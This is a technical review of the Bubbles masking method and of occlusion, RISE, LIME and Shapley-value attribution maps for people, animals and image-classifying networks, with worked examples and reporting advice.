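Forty-five students took part, 15 in each of three tasks. The pictures showed five men and five women, each with a neutral and a happy expression, and everyone learned the ten names beforehand. One group named the person, another judged the person's sex, and the third judged whether the face was expressive. Each student did two sessions of 500 trials without feedback. Bonnar and colleagues analysed only the second session, when the students knew the faces well, which left 7,500 trials per task.

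| Task | Apertures needed for 75% correct | Useful parts in the finest band | Most useful frequencies (cycles per face) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 33 | Both eyes, mouth and chin | 11.25 to 22.5 |
| Gender | 20 | The eye on the left of the picture | 5.62 to 22.5 |
| Expressive or not | 15 | Mouth | 5.62 to 11.25 |

The aperture counts do not measure how much information each task needs, because 75% correct is a harder target in the identity task. Guessing gives 10% correct with ten names but 50% with two choices.

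The mouth was useful in every band for identity and expression, but not in the finest bands for gender. The nose mattered less than the eyes and mouth in all three tasks. The maps for the three tasks were similar at the coarsest scale and differed mostly in fine detail. *Show me the features! Understanding recognition from the use of visual information* (Schyns, Bonnar and Gosselin, 2002) is a journal version of the work.

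Bonnar and colleagues also tested a computer observer on the tasks. It compared the visible fragments with stored pictures seen through the same apertures and chose the best match. They kept the number of apertures at the human average and added white noise to hold the computer at 75% correct. Its maps only partly matched the human ones, so people were not simply using the places where the faces differed most.

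The method also works with animals. In *Applying bubbles to localize features that control pigeons' visual discrimination behavior*, Gibson, Wasserman and colleagues (2005) trained pigeons to tell happy faces from neutral ones, or men's faces from women's. The pigeons used different features for the two tasks, and these overlapped with the features people used.

### The expected map for a linear observer

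Murray and Gold worked out what a Bubbles experiment recovers from a linear amplifier observer:

E[B] = u + v · b∗b∗(T∘(I_X − I_Y))

- T is the observer's template, and I_X − I_Y is the difference image.
- The symbol ∘ multiplies two images point by point. The product is positive where the template has the same sign as the difference image, negative where the signs differ, and zero where either is zero.
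- b is the shape of one aperture, and ∗ blurs an image with that shape. The formula blurs the product twice.
- u and v are constants that depend on the observer's accuracy and internal noise, among other things. They change the map's baseline and contrast but not its pattern.

To see where the two blurs come from, let N be an image with a 1 at the centre of each aperture and 0 elsewhere. The mask is then b∗N. When the signal is X, the observer's total is

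s = T · (I_X∘(b∗N)) + Z = N · (b∗(T∘I_X)) + Z

where the dot again means multiply and sum. The second form holds for any symmetrical aperture. It means that the observer responds as if it were applying the template b∗(T∘I_X) to the pattern of aperture centres. If no single location has much influence, the average of N over trials where the observer correctly answers X is a constant plus a multiple of this template. For correct Y answers it is a constant minus a multiple of b∗(T∘I_Y). Adding the two gives a constant plus a multiple of b∗(T∘(I_X − I_Y)), which is the product of the template and the difference image, blurred once. The experimenter averages masks and not aperture centres, which adds the second blur.

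The derivation assumes that the observer's total varies equally on X and Y trials and that the observer gives both responses equally often. The second assumption is easily broken. For example, suppose the four-pixel vernier observer has no internal noise and sees each pixel on half the trials, but its criterion is raised to 1.5. It now answers "raised" on only one trial in eight. It is right on six trials in eight when the lower-left pixel is visible and on four in eight when that pixel is hidden. The upper-right pixel has the same effect, and the lower-right pixel has none. The bubbles image therefore highlights the lower-left pixel, which is identical in both pictures, and misses the lower-right pixel, which differs. Raising the criterion would not change the shape of the same observer's classification image.

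### Represented, available and potent information

A smaller example shows how the two methods differ when the observer is unbiased. Suppose there are four locations and each aperture uncovers exactly one, so there is no blur. Signal X is 0.5 lighter than the grey background at locations 1 and 2, and signal Y is 0.5 darker there. Both signals match the background at locations 3 and 4, so the difference image is (1, 1, 0, 0). The observer's template is (1, 0, 1, 0), its criterion is 0, and its internal noise has a standard deviation of 0.5.

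Each location is visible on half the trials. When location 1 is visible, the observer is right 84% of the time. When it is hidden, the total contains only internal noise and the observer is right half the time, so overall accuracy is 67%. For the classification image, the signals are fully visible and the added noise has a standard deviation of 1.

| Location | Difference image | Template | Product | Bubbles image | Classification image |
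|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 2.16 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

In this example, u is 0.67 and v is 0.17. The bubbles image shows only location 1, while the classification image shows locations 1 and 3.

In 2002 Gosselin and Schyns proposed names for these kinds of information. *Represented information* is what a classification image recovers, here locations 1 and 3. *Available information* is whatever objectively helps distinguish the signals, here locations 1 and 2. *Potent information* is what a bubbles image recovers, here location 1. They suggested that potent information is the overlap of represented and available information. Murray and Gold's formula makes this exact for a linear observer by replacing overlap with multiplication.

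Multiplication, unlike overlap, also covers locations that are both represented and available but lower accuracy when visible. For example, an observer with a weight of −0.5 at location 2 takes lightness there as evidence for the wrong signal. It is right on 50% of trials when location 2 is visible and 67% when it is hidden. A researcher who reports only the bright parts of a bubbles image would miss this effect.

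Murray and Gold use the vernier landmark to show why the scheme fails for nonlinear observers. Suppose an observer can judge the right line only by comparing it with the left one, and guesses unless it can see both. Each line shows independently on half the trials. The observer is then right on 75% of trials when the left line shows and on 50% when it doesn't. The same is true of the right line, so the bubbles image marks both lines equally. The left line is therefore potent, but it is not available, because the difference image is zero there, and the product of that image and any template is zero there too.

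"Available" here means available to an ideal observer that is given the exact position of the lines. An ideal observer without the exact position would also do better with the landmark. Anyone using these terms for a network should therefore state what information the ideal observer is given, especially if the network was trained on pictures in which the positions of objects vary.

### A face network with 2,000 identities

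In *Using Psychophysical Methods to Understand Mechanisms of Face Identification* (2018), Xu, Garrod and colleagues applied Bubbles to a network that recognised computer-generated faces. They made 2,000 identities by combining 500 face shapes with two sexes and two ethnicities. They rendered each identity at three ages, with seven expressions, and with a range of head angles and light positions. The network was a ten-layer ResNet, a design in which shortcut connections carry a signal past a pair of layers and add it back in afterwards. It learned from 15.75 million pictures and correctly identified 99% of another 10.5 million.

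The Bubbles experiment used frontal views of faces, which the network recognised perfectly when shown whole. It split the faces into five frequency bands above a coarse base and sampled each band through Gaussian apertures. It ran 12,000 trials at each of ten densities, from 200 to 2,000 apertures in steps of 200, and did not adjust the number of apertures to reach a target accuracy.

They then calculated the *mutual information* between each pixel's visibility and the network's success. This is the number of bits by which knowing whether the pixel was visible reduces uncertainty about whether the answer was right:

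MI = Σ p(v, r) log₂ [ p(v, r) / (p(v) p(r)) ]

Here v is visible or hidden, r is right or wrong, and the sum runs over the four combinations. Location 1 in the small example has about 0.10 bits and the other three locations have none. A permutation test, which compares the real values with values from shuffled data, identified the pixels whose values were higher than expected by chance.

| Band | What the network used |
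|---|---|
| 1 (finest) | No specific features |
| 2 | Details of the eyebrows and nose |
| 3 | The centre of the face |
| 4 and 5 | Coarse information about the whole face |

A separate test supports the contrast between the first two bands. Removing the finest band from the whole face lowered accuracy only to 97%, but removing the second band as well lowered it to 16%. The network performed very poorly with any single band, so it depended on combinations of bands. The maps cannot show this dependence because they score each pixel separately.

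Xu and colleagues compared their results with a *class activation map*, which weights the outputs of the last convolutional layer by how much each contributes to the chosen class and adds them up. They enlarged the 7 by 7 map and averaged it over identities, and it highlighted regions similar to those found with Bubbles. This agreement is weak evidence that either map is right, because each cell covers a seventh of the picture's width and many methods would highlight the middle of a centred face. Bubbles can separate the frequency bands and requires only the network's answers, while a class activation map requires access to its layers.

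Mutual information has two drawbacks that the simple ratio does not. It has no sign, so a pixel that harms performance looks the same as one that helps. It can also mislead when a researcher pools trials from several densities. Suppose a pixel has no effect on performance. At a low density, it shows on 20% of trials and the network is right on 30%. At a high density, it shows on 80% and the network is right on 90%. If the two densities have equal numbers of trials, the network is right on 78% of trials when the pixel shows and 42% when it does not, because more of the face tends to be visible when the pixel shows. The ratio shifts by the same amount at every pixel, so its pattern doesn't change, but a significance test on the mutual information could mark the entire picture as useful. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the information within each density, or by shuffling only among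 trials of the same density.

### Digits, sounds and sleep recordings

Bubbles also works with sound. *Auditory bubbles reveal sparse time-frequency cues subserving identification of musical voices* describes a version that keeps small random patches of a recording's spectrogram, a chart of its energy at each time and frequency. A computer then turns the patches back into sound for the observer to identify.

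Thoret, Andrillon and colleagues (2021), in *Probing machine-learning classifiers using noise, bubbles, and reverse correlation*, extended this approach to classifiers in general, whether or not they are neural networks. They tried it on three:

- a convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits
- a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin, trained to tell speech from music
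- a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, trained to recognise stages of sleep from physiological recordings

In one study, each classifier received data that had been either randomly masked or altered with added noise. The masks revealed "discriminative information", the parts of the input that most affect the decision. For a linear classifier these are the potent parts, and a bubbles image does not show any weight on a part that is the same across classes. The added noise revealed "represented information", the features most typical of each category.

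Thoret's *PROISE* provides code that generates the masks, applies them to sample inputs, and computes a map for each class from the classifier's predictions. The samples normally come from the training set, but if it is unavailable, the experimenter can use specially generated noise instead.

Thoret and colleagues found the features easy to interpret in all three cases, and reported that on the digit network the method could match the best explanation methods of the time. The comparison is better evidence than the ease of interpretation, because Borji and Lin had already shown with their digit maps that a map can be easy to recognise and still capture little of what a classifier does.

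*Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis* (Thoret, Andrillon and colleagues, 2024) later applied the added-noise version to a question whose answer nobody knew. The researchers recorded 22 women reading aloud before and after two nights of at most three hours' sleep. Subtracting the average "before" recording from the average "after" recording gave no clear pattern. But a support vector machine could tell the two apart, and the maps showed that it relied on slow changes related to the melody and rhythm of speech and to the quality of the voice. It scored 77% when its training data included other recordings of the same speakers, but only 56% on speakers who weren't in the training data, where chance was 50%. The maps therefore describe cues in these speakers' voices and are much weaker evidence about sleepy voices in general.

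### Choosing the apertures for a network

Aperture size sets the finest detail the map can show. Gaussian apertures with standard deviation σ in effect blur the map twice, which is the same as blurring it once with a standard deviation of 1.41σ. A single useful point therefore appears as a spot about 3.3σ wide at half its height, so apertures with σ = 10 pixels cannot separate an eye from an eyebrow 20 pixels away. As a rule of thumb, σ should be at most about 0.3 times the distance between the features to be separated.

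If the image is split into frequency bands, each band needs its own aperture size. Bonnar and colleagues' apertures, scaled to a picture 224 pixels wide, would have standard deviations of about 5, 11, 21, 42 and 84 pixels. A researcher who is not interested in frequency can use one aperture size and a single mask, which leaves fewer values to estimate.

Smaller apertures give a sharper map, but each reveals less. A Gaussian aperture lets through about as much as a clear disc with an area of 2πσ². With σ = 10, thirty apertures at random positions reveal just under a third of a 224-by-224 picture, allowing for overlaps. Halving σ requires four times as many apertures to reveal the same area. Where apertures overlap, their transparencies can add up to more than 1, so the code should cap the sum at 1 to avoid raising the picture's contrast above normal.

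The right number of apertures depends on the network and the pictures. If the network is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, the trials give almost no information about which parts of the picture it relies on. A sensible target is an accuracy halfway between guessing and the network's accuracy on whole pictures, which is 75% for a two-choice task that it normally gets right every time. The experimenter can try several numbers of apertures, with a few hundred trials each, and use the one that comes closest to this target throughout the main experiment.

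The number of apertures needs continual adjustment for people because they improve with practice. In *Reading between Eye Saccades*, the average number needed fell from 332 in the first half of the experiment to 252 in the second. Individuals in the first half needed from 222 to 530. A network with fixed weights does not improve, so a constant density works and avoids the pooling problem. The network also has no internal noise, so only new masks add information.

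Pictures differ in difficulty too. An average accuracy of 50% could mean that the network always recognises half the pictures and never recognises the others. The experimenter would learn nothing from those trials, so it is worth checking accuracy for each picture and setting the number of apertures separately where necessary.

Combining masks from different pictures makes sense only if the same features fall in the same places, as in frontal faces or centred digits. For ordinary photographs, the experimenter should make a separate map for each picture from thousands of masks.

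Murray and Gold's formula assumes that a hidden location contributes nothing, but the grey mask may itself raise the network's score for some class. Before the main run, the experimenter should count how often the network chooses each class for masked pictures. If it favours one class in a two-choice task, adding a constant to the other class's score can restore the balance.

Seeing only fragments of an image can change how an observer does the task, so Murray and Gold also suggest a gentler mask. The experimenter multiplies the contrast at each pixel by a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of, for example, 0.1, which leaves the whole image visible. For a linear amplifier observer, this recovers the same information as the usual apertures. Such small changes rarely cause a network to make mistakes, so the image itself has to be faint or noisy enough to cause them.

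## Occlusion and random-mask explanations of networks

Bubbles needs trials on which the observer answers incorrectly, but a network's class score can fall even when its label stays the same. Machine-learning researchers map what a network relied on in a single photograph by hiding parts of the image, one patch at a time or in random combinations, and measuring how this score changes.

An example with a picture of a bicycle shows how these maps work and how they can mislead. Suppose only the two wheels affect the score for "bicycle", and each wheel is either fully visible or fully hidden. An *either-wheel* network gives a score of 1 if at least one wheel is visible and 0 otherwise. A *both-wheels* network gives 1 if both wheels are visible and 0 otherwise. Both networks give the whole picture a score of 1.

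### Covering one patch at a time

To make an occlusion map with Zeiler and Fergus's method:

1. Run the network on the whole image x and record its score f(x) for the class of interest.
2. Replace a square patch with grey and record the new score.
3. Restore the patch, move the square a few pixels and repeat until it has covered the whole image.
4. Plot the drop in score at each position of the square.

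For a patch P, the drop is

O(P) = f(x) − f(x with P replaced)

Sarpong and Commey (2026) use this definition in a recent survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the remaining probability of the correct class instead of the drop, so low values in their maps mark the important places.

They also recorded the most probable label at each position of the square. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the label was "Pomeranian" at most positions but changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and not the ball. A map of the Pomeranian score alone would show the drop but not which class replaced it.

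For each photograph, Zeiler and Fergus also found the filter in the fifth layer that responded most strongly. In a picture of a car, that filter responded to text on the bodywork, but covering a wheel lowered the probability of the correct class more than covering the text did. In another picture, the filter responded to people's faces, while the correct label depended on a dog. A network's decision therefore does not always depend on its most active part.

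In the bicycle example, covering one wheel lowers the both-wheels network's score from 1 to 0. The either-wheel network's score doesn't change, so its occlusion map is blank unless the patch can cover both wheels at once. A blank area in an occlusion map means that the network doesn't need that area while everything else is visible, but the network may still use it.

### Averaging random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hid many parts of the picture at once. RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, works as follows for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels:

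1. Make a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 (visible) or 0 (hidden) with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, using interpolation to blend neighbouring cells smoothly.
3. Cut a 224-by-224 piece from a random position in the enlarged grid. This is the mask.
4. Multiply the picture by the mask and record the network's score for the chosen class.
5. Repeat with thousands of masks, then average them, weighting each mask by its score.

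Petsiuk and colleagues studied two convolutional networks, using 4,000 masks per picture for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. They chose a coarse grid because hiding individual pixels at random can change a network's score erratically, and there are far too many possible pixel-level masks to sample well.

The result at location λ is

S(λ) = Σ f(x∘Mᵢ) Mᵢ(λ) / (N · E[M(λ)])

where Mᵢ is the i-th mask, N is the number of masks and E[M(λ)] is the average visibility of the location. If the masks contain only zeros and ones, this estimates the network's average score when λ is visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) also derives.

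In one photograph of several sheep, ResNet50 also detected a cow. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep. The map is evidence of where the error arose but not of this explanation, which one could test by recolouring the sheep. RISE works with any numerical output. Petsiuk and colleagues also used it on a captioning network, mapping the probability of "horse" and then "carriage" as the next word.

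To compare RISE with other methods, they removed pixels in order of importance, starting with the highest value in the map, and measured the area under the curve of the class probability. In this deletion test, a smaller area is better. In the insertion test, they started from a blurred picture and restored the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better. The results for ResNet50 on ImageNet were:

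| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal activity and gradients | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME, which fits a linear formula to masked pictures | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE did best, but it also used the most computation, running the network 8,000 times per picture against 1,000 for LIME. The sliding patch measured 64 by 64 pixels and moved in steps of eight pixels, which takes 441 runs if it stays inside the picture. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of RISE's advantage comes from the random combinations and how much from the extra runs or the choice of patch size.

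### The same estimator as Bubbles

The formulas for a bubbles image and a RISE map are almost identical:

Bubbles: B(λ) = Σ rᵢ Mᵢ(λ) / Σ Mᵢ(λ)

RISE: S(λ) = Σ fᵢ Mᵢ(λ) / (N · E[M(λ)])

Here rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and fᵢ is the score for the masked picture. If we replace fᵢ with rᵢ, the numerators are the same. The only remaining difference is that Bubbles divides by the location's actual total visibility and RISE divides by its expected total. The ratio of the two totals approaches 1 as the number of masks grows.

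The Bubbles formula is slightly better than the RISE formula when the number of masks is limited. Suppose a network's score is 0.75 whatever the mask hides. The Bubbles formula gives exactly 0.75 everywhere. With 4,000 on-off masks at half visibility, the RISE formula gives values that vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.012. The Bubbles formula avoids this variation by dividing by the actual total, which needs no extra runs.

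None of the RISE paper's 33 references is to Gosselin and Schyns, who had published Bubbles 17 years earlier, or to Murray and Gold's analysis of what the method recovers.

The experiments differ more than the formulas do:

| | Bubbles, as used by Bonnar and colleagues | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures in one map | 20 pictures of faces | One photograph |
| Response | Right or wrong | Score for one class |
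| Masks | Gaussian apertures, separate for each of five frequency bands | Smoothed grid cells, one mask for the whole picture |
| Density | Adjusted to keep people at 75% correct | Half the cells visible |

RISE does not need the aligned pictures that Bonnar and colleagues used, but a map of one photograph is weak evidence about how the network recognises the class in general.

Using a score instead of correctness can also change which locations stand out. Suppose the four-pixel vernier observer has no internal noise and its total s is the score. We apply RISE to the raised picture, showing each pixel on half the masks and setting hidden pixels to the background value. The score averages 1.5 over the masks that show the lower-left pixel, 1.5 over those that show the upper-right pixel, and 1 for each of the other two pixels. The map therefore highlights the lower-left and upper-right pixels,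 as the occlusion map with a background cover did.

The bubbles image of the same observer highlighted the two right-hand pixels. The lower-left pixel raises s in both pictures, which helps the observer answer correctly when the right line is raised but hurts when the lines are level, so the effects cancel when the experimenter combines the two pictures. RISE finds the pixels that raised one score, while Bubbles finds those that help the observer tell the pictures apart.

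### When either feature is enough, and when both are needed

Now suppose random masks leave each wheel visible with probability p, independently of the other. A wheel's *random-mask effect* is the average score when that wheel is visible minus the average score when it is hidden.

For the either-wheel network, the score is always 1 when the first wheel is visible. When the first wheel is hidden, the score is 1 only if the other wheel is visible, so the score averages p and the effect is 1 − p.

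For the both-wheels network, the average is p when the first wheel is visible and 0 when it is hidden, so the effect is p.

A third network, in which each wheel simply adds 0.5 to the score, is useful for comparison:

| Measure for one wheel | Either wheel is enough | Both are needed | Each adds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop when only this wheel is covered | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Random-mask effect, p = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
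| Random-mask effect, p = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Random-mask effect, p = 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At p = 0.5, the density that Petsiuk and colleagues used, the effect is the same for all three networks. The raw RISE values still differ. They are 1 at the wheels and 0.75 in the background for the either-wheel network, and 0.5 and 0.25 for the both-wheels network. But the wheels exceed the background by 0.25 in each case, so the maps look identical if the colour scale runs from the lowest value to the highest.

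Varying the density p distinguishes the networks. As p approaches 1, nearly everything else is visible and the effect approaches that of occlusion. As p approaches 0, the effect approaches that of showing one wheel by itself.

The choice of density matters more when many features are involved. If any one of five features is enough, the effect of each is (1 − p)⁴, which is only 0.06 at p = 0.5 but 0.66 at p = 0.1. If all five are needed, the effect of each is p⁴, which reaches 0.66 only when the masks leave about 90% of the picture visible. A network that recognises a texture repeated across an object could therefore have a faint map at p = 0.5 even though it relies heavily on that texture.

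Bubbles studies usually adjust the density to reach a target score, which can hide the difference again. To score 1 on half the masks, the either-wheel network needs p = 0.29 and the both-wheels network needs p = 0.71. At those densities, the effect of a wheel is 0.71 for both networks. The maps therefore match even though the both-wheels network needs more of the picture, so a report should state the density as well as the target.

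Once a map has identified two candidate regions, a researcher can test them more directly with four pictures: one with both regions visible, one with only the first hidden, one with only the second hidden, and one with both hidden. The either-wheel network scores 1 unless both wheels are hidden, while the both-wheels network scores 0 if either is hidden. A researcher who has saved the masks and scores can make the same comparison without running the network again by grouping the masks by which of the two regions they left visible.

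### LIME and Shapley values

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, describe occlusion, RISE and LIME as versions of one procedure: make masks, apply them to the picture, run the network and combine the scores. The methods differ in their masks and in how they combine the scores.

LIME usually divides a photograph into *superpixels*, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It hides random combinations of them and fits a linear formula to the scores:

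f ≈ φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

Here zᵢ is 1 if region i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and the fitted weight φᵢ is the region's value in the map. Masked pictures that resemble the original count more in the fit, and a penalty keeps the formula simple.

If all four combinations of wheels count equally and there is no penalty, each wheel gets a weight of 0.5 for both the either-wheel and the both-wheels network. If the picture with no wheels counts for almost nothing, the weights approach 0 for the either-wheel network and 1 for the both-wheels network, as with occlusion. LIME's result therefore depends on how quickly the weighting falls off as more of the picture is hidden.

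*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For a picture, imagine uncovering the regions one at a time in a random order. A region's Shapley value is the average rise in the score when it appears:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a set of regions already visible, v(S) is the score with only those regions showing minus the score with everything hidden, and d is the total number of regions. The fraction is the probability that exactly the regions in S come before region i.

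The first wheel to appear adds 1 in the either-wheel network, while the second adds 1 in the both-wheels network. In each case, the other wheel adds nothing. Each wheel is equally likely to come first, so each has a value of 0.5 in both networks. Sarpong and Commey get the same result for the product of two inputs, which behaves like the both-wheels network.

A Shapley value is also the average of the random-mask effect over all densities from 0 to 1. The averages of 1 − p and p are both 0.5, so the Shapley value does not distinguish the two networks. At p = 0.5, the random-mask effect is the *Banzhaf value*, another measure from game theory, which gives every combination of the other regions equal weight.

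*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) gives a small example that helps explain why plotting this effect is better than plotting the raw RISE average. In terms of pictures, suppose regions A, B and C score 1, 2 and 4 when shown alone. A and B together score 3, A and C score 5, B and C score 7, and all three score 8.

| Region | Average score when visible | Average when hidden | Random-mask effect | Shapley value |
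|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.25 | 3.25 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

With on-off masks and p = 0.5, the RISE formula estimates the raw averages. These averages make A look more than two-thirds as important as C, although A never adds more than 1, and they sum to 15.25 instead of 8. Subtracting each region's average when hidden fixes both problems here. The resulting effects match the Shapley values because at most two regions interact at a time, but in general the two can differ.

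Exact Shapley values require a score for every combination of regions, which would take about 560 trillion runs for the 49 regions of a 7-by-7 grid. KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of masks. It fits the same linear formula as LIME, but weights the masks to give Shapley values and requires the values to add up to the whole score.

### Choosing patches, grids and densities

A patch should be large enough to hide a whole feature, because the network may otherwise be able to use the part still visible. It should also be small enough to locate the feature, since a single important point appears in an occlusion map as a square the size of the patch. These aims conflict, so it is best to try at least two sizes. If a large patch lowers the score much more than the total drop from covering the same area with small patches one at a time, the area probably contains features that can replace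 one another. For the either-wheel network, for example, small patches have no effect, but a patch over both wheels lowers the score by 1.

The grid in RISE involves the same choice. With 7 by 7 cells on a 224-pixel picture, one important point appears as a spot roughly 50 pixels wide at half its maximum value. Smaller cells tend to give more precise maps for pictures with several objects of the same kind, according to *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022). But masks with small cells seldom hide a large feature completely. If a wheel fills four cells and each cell is hidden half the time, only one mask in 16 hides all four.

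A smooth map can still be inaccurate. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for object detectors, describes RISE maps as smooth and "noise-free" because the masks have soft edges. But Petsiuk and colleagues published failures with background noise, and noted that the problem was worse when objects varied in size. Soft masks turn random errors into smooth blobs that are easy to mistake for features.

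As with Bubbles, a short pilot can find a suitable density, here one where the average score is about halfway between the scores for the hidden and whole pictures. The main experiment should also include a sparser and a denser setting, such as p = 0.25 and p = 0.75, with a separate map for each. If a region's effect shrinks as p rises, other regions can probably replace it. If the effect grows, the region probably works with others. A constant effect suggests the region contributes independently. At low densities, masked pictures look less like the training pictures, which can distort the scores, so the four-picture test is a useful check on any conclusion about two regions.

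A region may also lower the score, as a tennis ball might for "Pomeranian", so the map should keep negative values. The random-mask effect keeps them, as does a correlation between each pixel's visibility and the score. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) uses such correlations in CorrRISE, a version of RISE. CorrRISE masks faces, records a network's similarity scores between the masked faces and other faces, and maps the regions that raise the scores separately from those that lower them.

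### What to report

Using probabilities as the score can make independent features look interchangeable. Suppose a network chooses between "bicycle" and one rival class. Before conversion to probabilities, the bicycle score exceeds the rival's by 8 points when both wheels are visible, 4 when one is and 0 when neither is, so each wheel adds 4 points to the lead regardless of the other. The usual conversion gives bicycle probabilities of 99.97%, 98.2% and 50%. Covering one wheel lowers the probability by less than two percentage points, so a map based on probabilities resembles that of a network that needs only one wheel, whichever it is. Zeiler and Fergus used probabilities, as did Petsiuk and colleagues. A map based on the unconverted scores takes no extra runs, because the network already computes those scores to get the probabilities.

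Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution maps. Applied to occlusion and RISE, it means reporting at least:

- the network, the class and whether the score is a probability
- the size of the patches or grid cells
- the replacement for hidden areas
- the step between patches, or the density, number and random seed of the masks
- how the values were scaled or cut off for display, and whether negative values were kept

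Most image networks first shift and rescale the pixel values, and the colour that replaces a masked area can depend on whether the code applies the mask before or after this step. Multiplying by zero before the step makes the area black, but *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that doing so afterwards gives the area the colour that the step converts to zero. This is usually a grey if the step subtracts the average colour of the training pictures.

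Sarpong and Commey still list RISE among the preferred methods for convolutional image networks. Their survey covers work up to the end of 2024, with one later addition, so it is a better guide to established methods than to the newest ones. They consider attribution for large language models largely an open problem, partly because it is unclear whether to hide a word, a phrase or a whole document at a time.

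They also argue that researchers can learn about a network from a disagreement between two methods only if the methods share the same assumptions, including how they choose what to hide. This is sensible when maps differ in several ways at once, but too strict when the researcher changes only one setting. For a network that adds up independent features, occlusion and random masks at any density give the same effects if the score and the replacement stay the same. If the results differ by more than sampling error, the features interact, and the direction of the difference shows whether they substitute for one another or work together.

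## Checking whether the masking changed what the observer does

Bubbles, occlusion and random masks test an observer on altered pictures, but researchers usually want to know what the observer does with intact ones. A person who sees only fragments may switch to features they would otherwise ignore, and a network may respond to the masks themselves. Vision scientists argued in 2004 over whether Bubbles changes people's strategies, and machine-learning researchers later found that masks cause a similar problem in networks.

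### Fat and thin squares seen through bubbles

Murray and Gold tested Bubbles on the fat-or-thin task, which uses four clipped discs. Gold and colleagues had already measured classification images for this task. In the illusory version, the discs face inwards to suggest a square, and in the fragmented version they all face the same way. Rotating each disc by 10 degrees makes the figure fat or thin.

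Three students viewed these figures through an average of 30 Gaussian apertures, each with a standard deviation one-fifth of a disc's radius. A staircase adjusted the number of apertures to keep the students' accuracy at about 71%.

In the fragmented version, all three students' bubbles images peaked at two or three discs. With added noise, Gold and colleagues' three observers each used only one disc, and Murray found the same in five more people in 2002. If the method made no difference, the chance that the three people who used several discs would be the three who saw bubbles is 1 in 165. In the illusory version, one student used a single disc, whereas everyone in the added-noise experiments used one or two whole sides of the square.

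The experiments differed in other ways too. Gold and colleagues used smaller, black discs and rotated them by only 1.75 degrees. But Murray had repeated their result with white discs the same size as those the students saw, rotated by up to 8 degrees, so these differences probably do not explain the change.

Bubbles can produce such a map for a simple observer that uses the top-left disc whenever that disc is visible, and otherwise uses any other disc it can see. The observer answers correctly if at least one disc is visible and guesses if none is. To keep it at 71% correct, each disc has to be visible on about 13% of trials. For each of the four discs, the observer is then right on every trial where that disc is visible and on 67% of trials where it is hidden. The bubbles image therefore marks all four discs equally, although the observer uses only the top-left one when it sees the whole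 figure.

The students' bubbles images were also blank in the gaps between the discs, where people see illusory edges. Experiments with added noise had shown that people use these gaps. An aperture over a gap reveals the same grey as the screen, so it can't help or hinder anyone, and no bubbles image could show this part of people's strategy.

Because of this blind spot, a bubbles image would differ from a classification image even if the person's strategy stayed the same. To account for this, Murray and Gold used their formula for the expected bubbles image to convert the earlier classification images into predicted bubbles images. If people kept their usual strategy, their bubbles images should have peaked at the discs' vertical edges in the illusory version and only at the top-left disc in the fragmented version. The students' bubbles images did not match these predictions.

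Showing spatial-frequency bands separately can have the same effect. Murray and Gold cite experiments in which people relied on a narrow band of frequencies to identify intact letters. When the experimenters showed one band at a time, people could use whichever band appeared.

### Why the original control did not settle the matter

Gosselin and Schyns had anticipated the problem in 2001. After using Bubbles to find which parts of a face helped people identify it, they tested people on whole faces, on the helpful "diagnostic" parts alone, and on the unhelpful parts alone. Over a range of viewing times, people did about as well with the diagnostic parts as with whole faces, and much worse with the unhelpful parts. Gosselin and Schyns concluded that the diagnostic parts were the ones people use to identify whole faces.

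Murray and Gold objected that the three kinds of picture had the same total contrast energy, which is the sum of the squared differences from the background. If the diagnostic parts contain half the energy of a face, equalising the totals raises their contrast by about 41%. People did slightly better with the diagnostic parts than with whole faces, and Gosselin and Schyns themselves thought the extra contrast was the likely reason. At normal contrast, people might have done worse with the diagnostic parts than with the whole face.

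Even with matched contrast, equal accuracy would have shown only that the diagnostic parts are enough for the task, not which parts people use when the whole face is visible. In the four-disc example, the observer is always right with either the whole figure or just the discs that the bubbles image marks, but it uses only one of those discs. People might also use more of a whole face but combine the information less efficiently, or the extra parts might help while neighbouring features interfere with one another.

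### The reply and the rejoinder

Gosselin and Schyns replied in *No troubles with bubbles*, and Murray and Gold (2004) answered them point by point in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns*. The exchange covered what a bubbles image can recover and whether the method changes people's strategies.

Gosselin and Schyns argued that the linear amplifier model is too simple to set standards for research on visual categorisation. They also argued that a bubbles image does recover a linear observer's template wherever it matters. One-pixel apertures add no blur, so dividing the bubbles image by the difference image gives the template.

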